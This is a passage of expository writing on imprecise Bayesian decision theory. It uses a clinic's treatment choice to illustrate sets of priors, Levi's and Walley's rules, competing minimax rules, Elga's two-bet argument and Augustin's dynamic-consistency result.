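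That is awkward for anyone who adopts sets to avoid going beyond the evidence. The philosopher Susanna Rinard concludes that total ignorance is never a legitimate state of belief. Vallinder, in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, argues that the difficulty applies generally to the view that a set should contain every prior compatible with the evidence.

Another proposal is to remove priors that gave the observed data a very low probability. This would let the data narrow the set, but it needs a cutoff. The Beta(30,70) prior gave 12 responses about a twenty-seventh of the highest probability any prior could give. A rule that removed any prior below a tenth of that maximum would discard this prior and, with it, the clinic's records, much as an analyst does when a prior fails a test for conflict with the data.

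### Decisions when the range crosses the threshold

With the contamination class at ε = 0.1, the clinic's estimate after 12 responses lies between 0.35 and 0.58. This range includes the rival treatment's 0.45, so whether the clinic should keep its treatment or switch to the rival depends on which prior in the class it uses.

Levi's rule permits any option that is best under at least one prior in the set, so the clinic may choose either. Walley preferred a rule that is more permissive when there are more than two options, but with two it gives the clinic no more help. Both rules accurately reflect the disagreement among the priors, but the doctor still has to choose between the options on other grounds.

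Minimax rules do give an answer, based on the worst case, but two reasonable ways of being careful lead to opposite choices here. Under the most cautious rule, the clinic compares the lowest expected response rate of each option, which is 35% for its own treatment and 45% for the rival, so it should switch. Under another rule, the clinic compares how much it could lose by choosing wrongly. It could lose 10 percentage points by keeping its treatment if the pessimistic prior is right, and 13 by switching if the optimistic one is right, so it should keep its treatment.

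Using a set of priors can also lead someone to pass up a guaranteed profit over a sequence of decisions. Elga imagines two bets on an event you know nothing about. The first loses $10 if the event happens and wins $15 if it doesn't, and the second does the reverse. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5. But someone whose probabilities for the event run from 0 to 1 may find each bet, on its own, neither better nor worse than refusing, and so may turn down both. Elga concludes that rational people must have precise probabilities.

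Chandler (in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*) and others found a decision rule for sets that forbids refusing both bets, and Elga acknowledged this in a correction. But the rule has counterintuitive results in other problems. Some defenders of sets say that refusing both bets is permissible, though this seems strange when the person knows that both are coming. Bradley defends sets of probabilities in a thesis on scientific uncertainty but reaches largely negative conclusions about how to make decisions with them.

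With one prior, choosing the best option after each possible result is also the best plan before the data are seen. Augustin shows in *On the Suboptimality of the Generalized Bayes Rule and Robust Bayesian Procedures* that this is no longer true with a set of priors. A clinic that applies a minimax rule after each result guards against whichever prior is worst for that result. The worst prior after 6 responses may differ from the worst after 12, so the clinic can end up guarding against a combination that no single prior in the set describes. It could do better by comparing complete plans before it treats anyone, such as "keep the treatment if at least 11 patients respond", and choosing the one with the best worst case.
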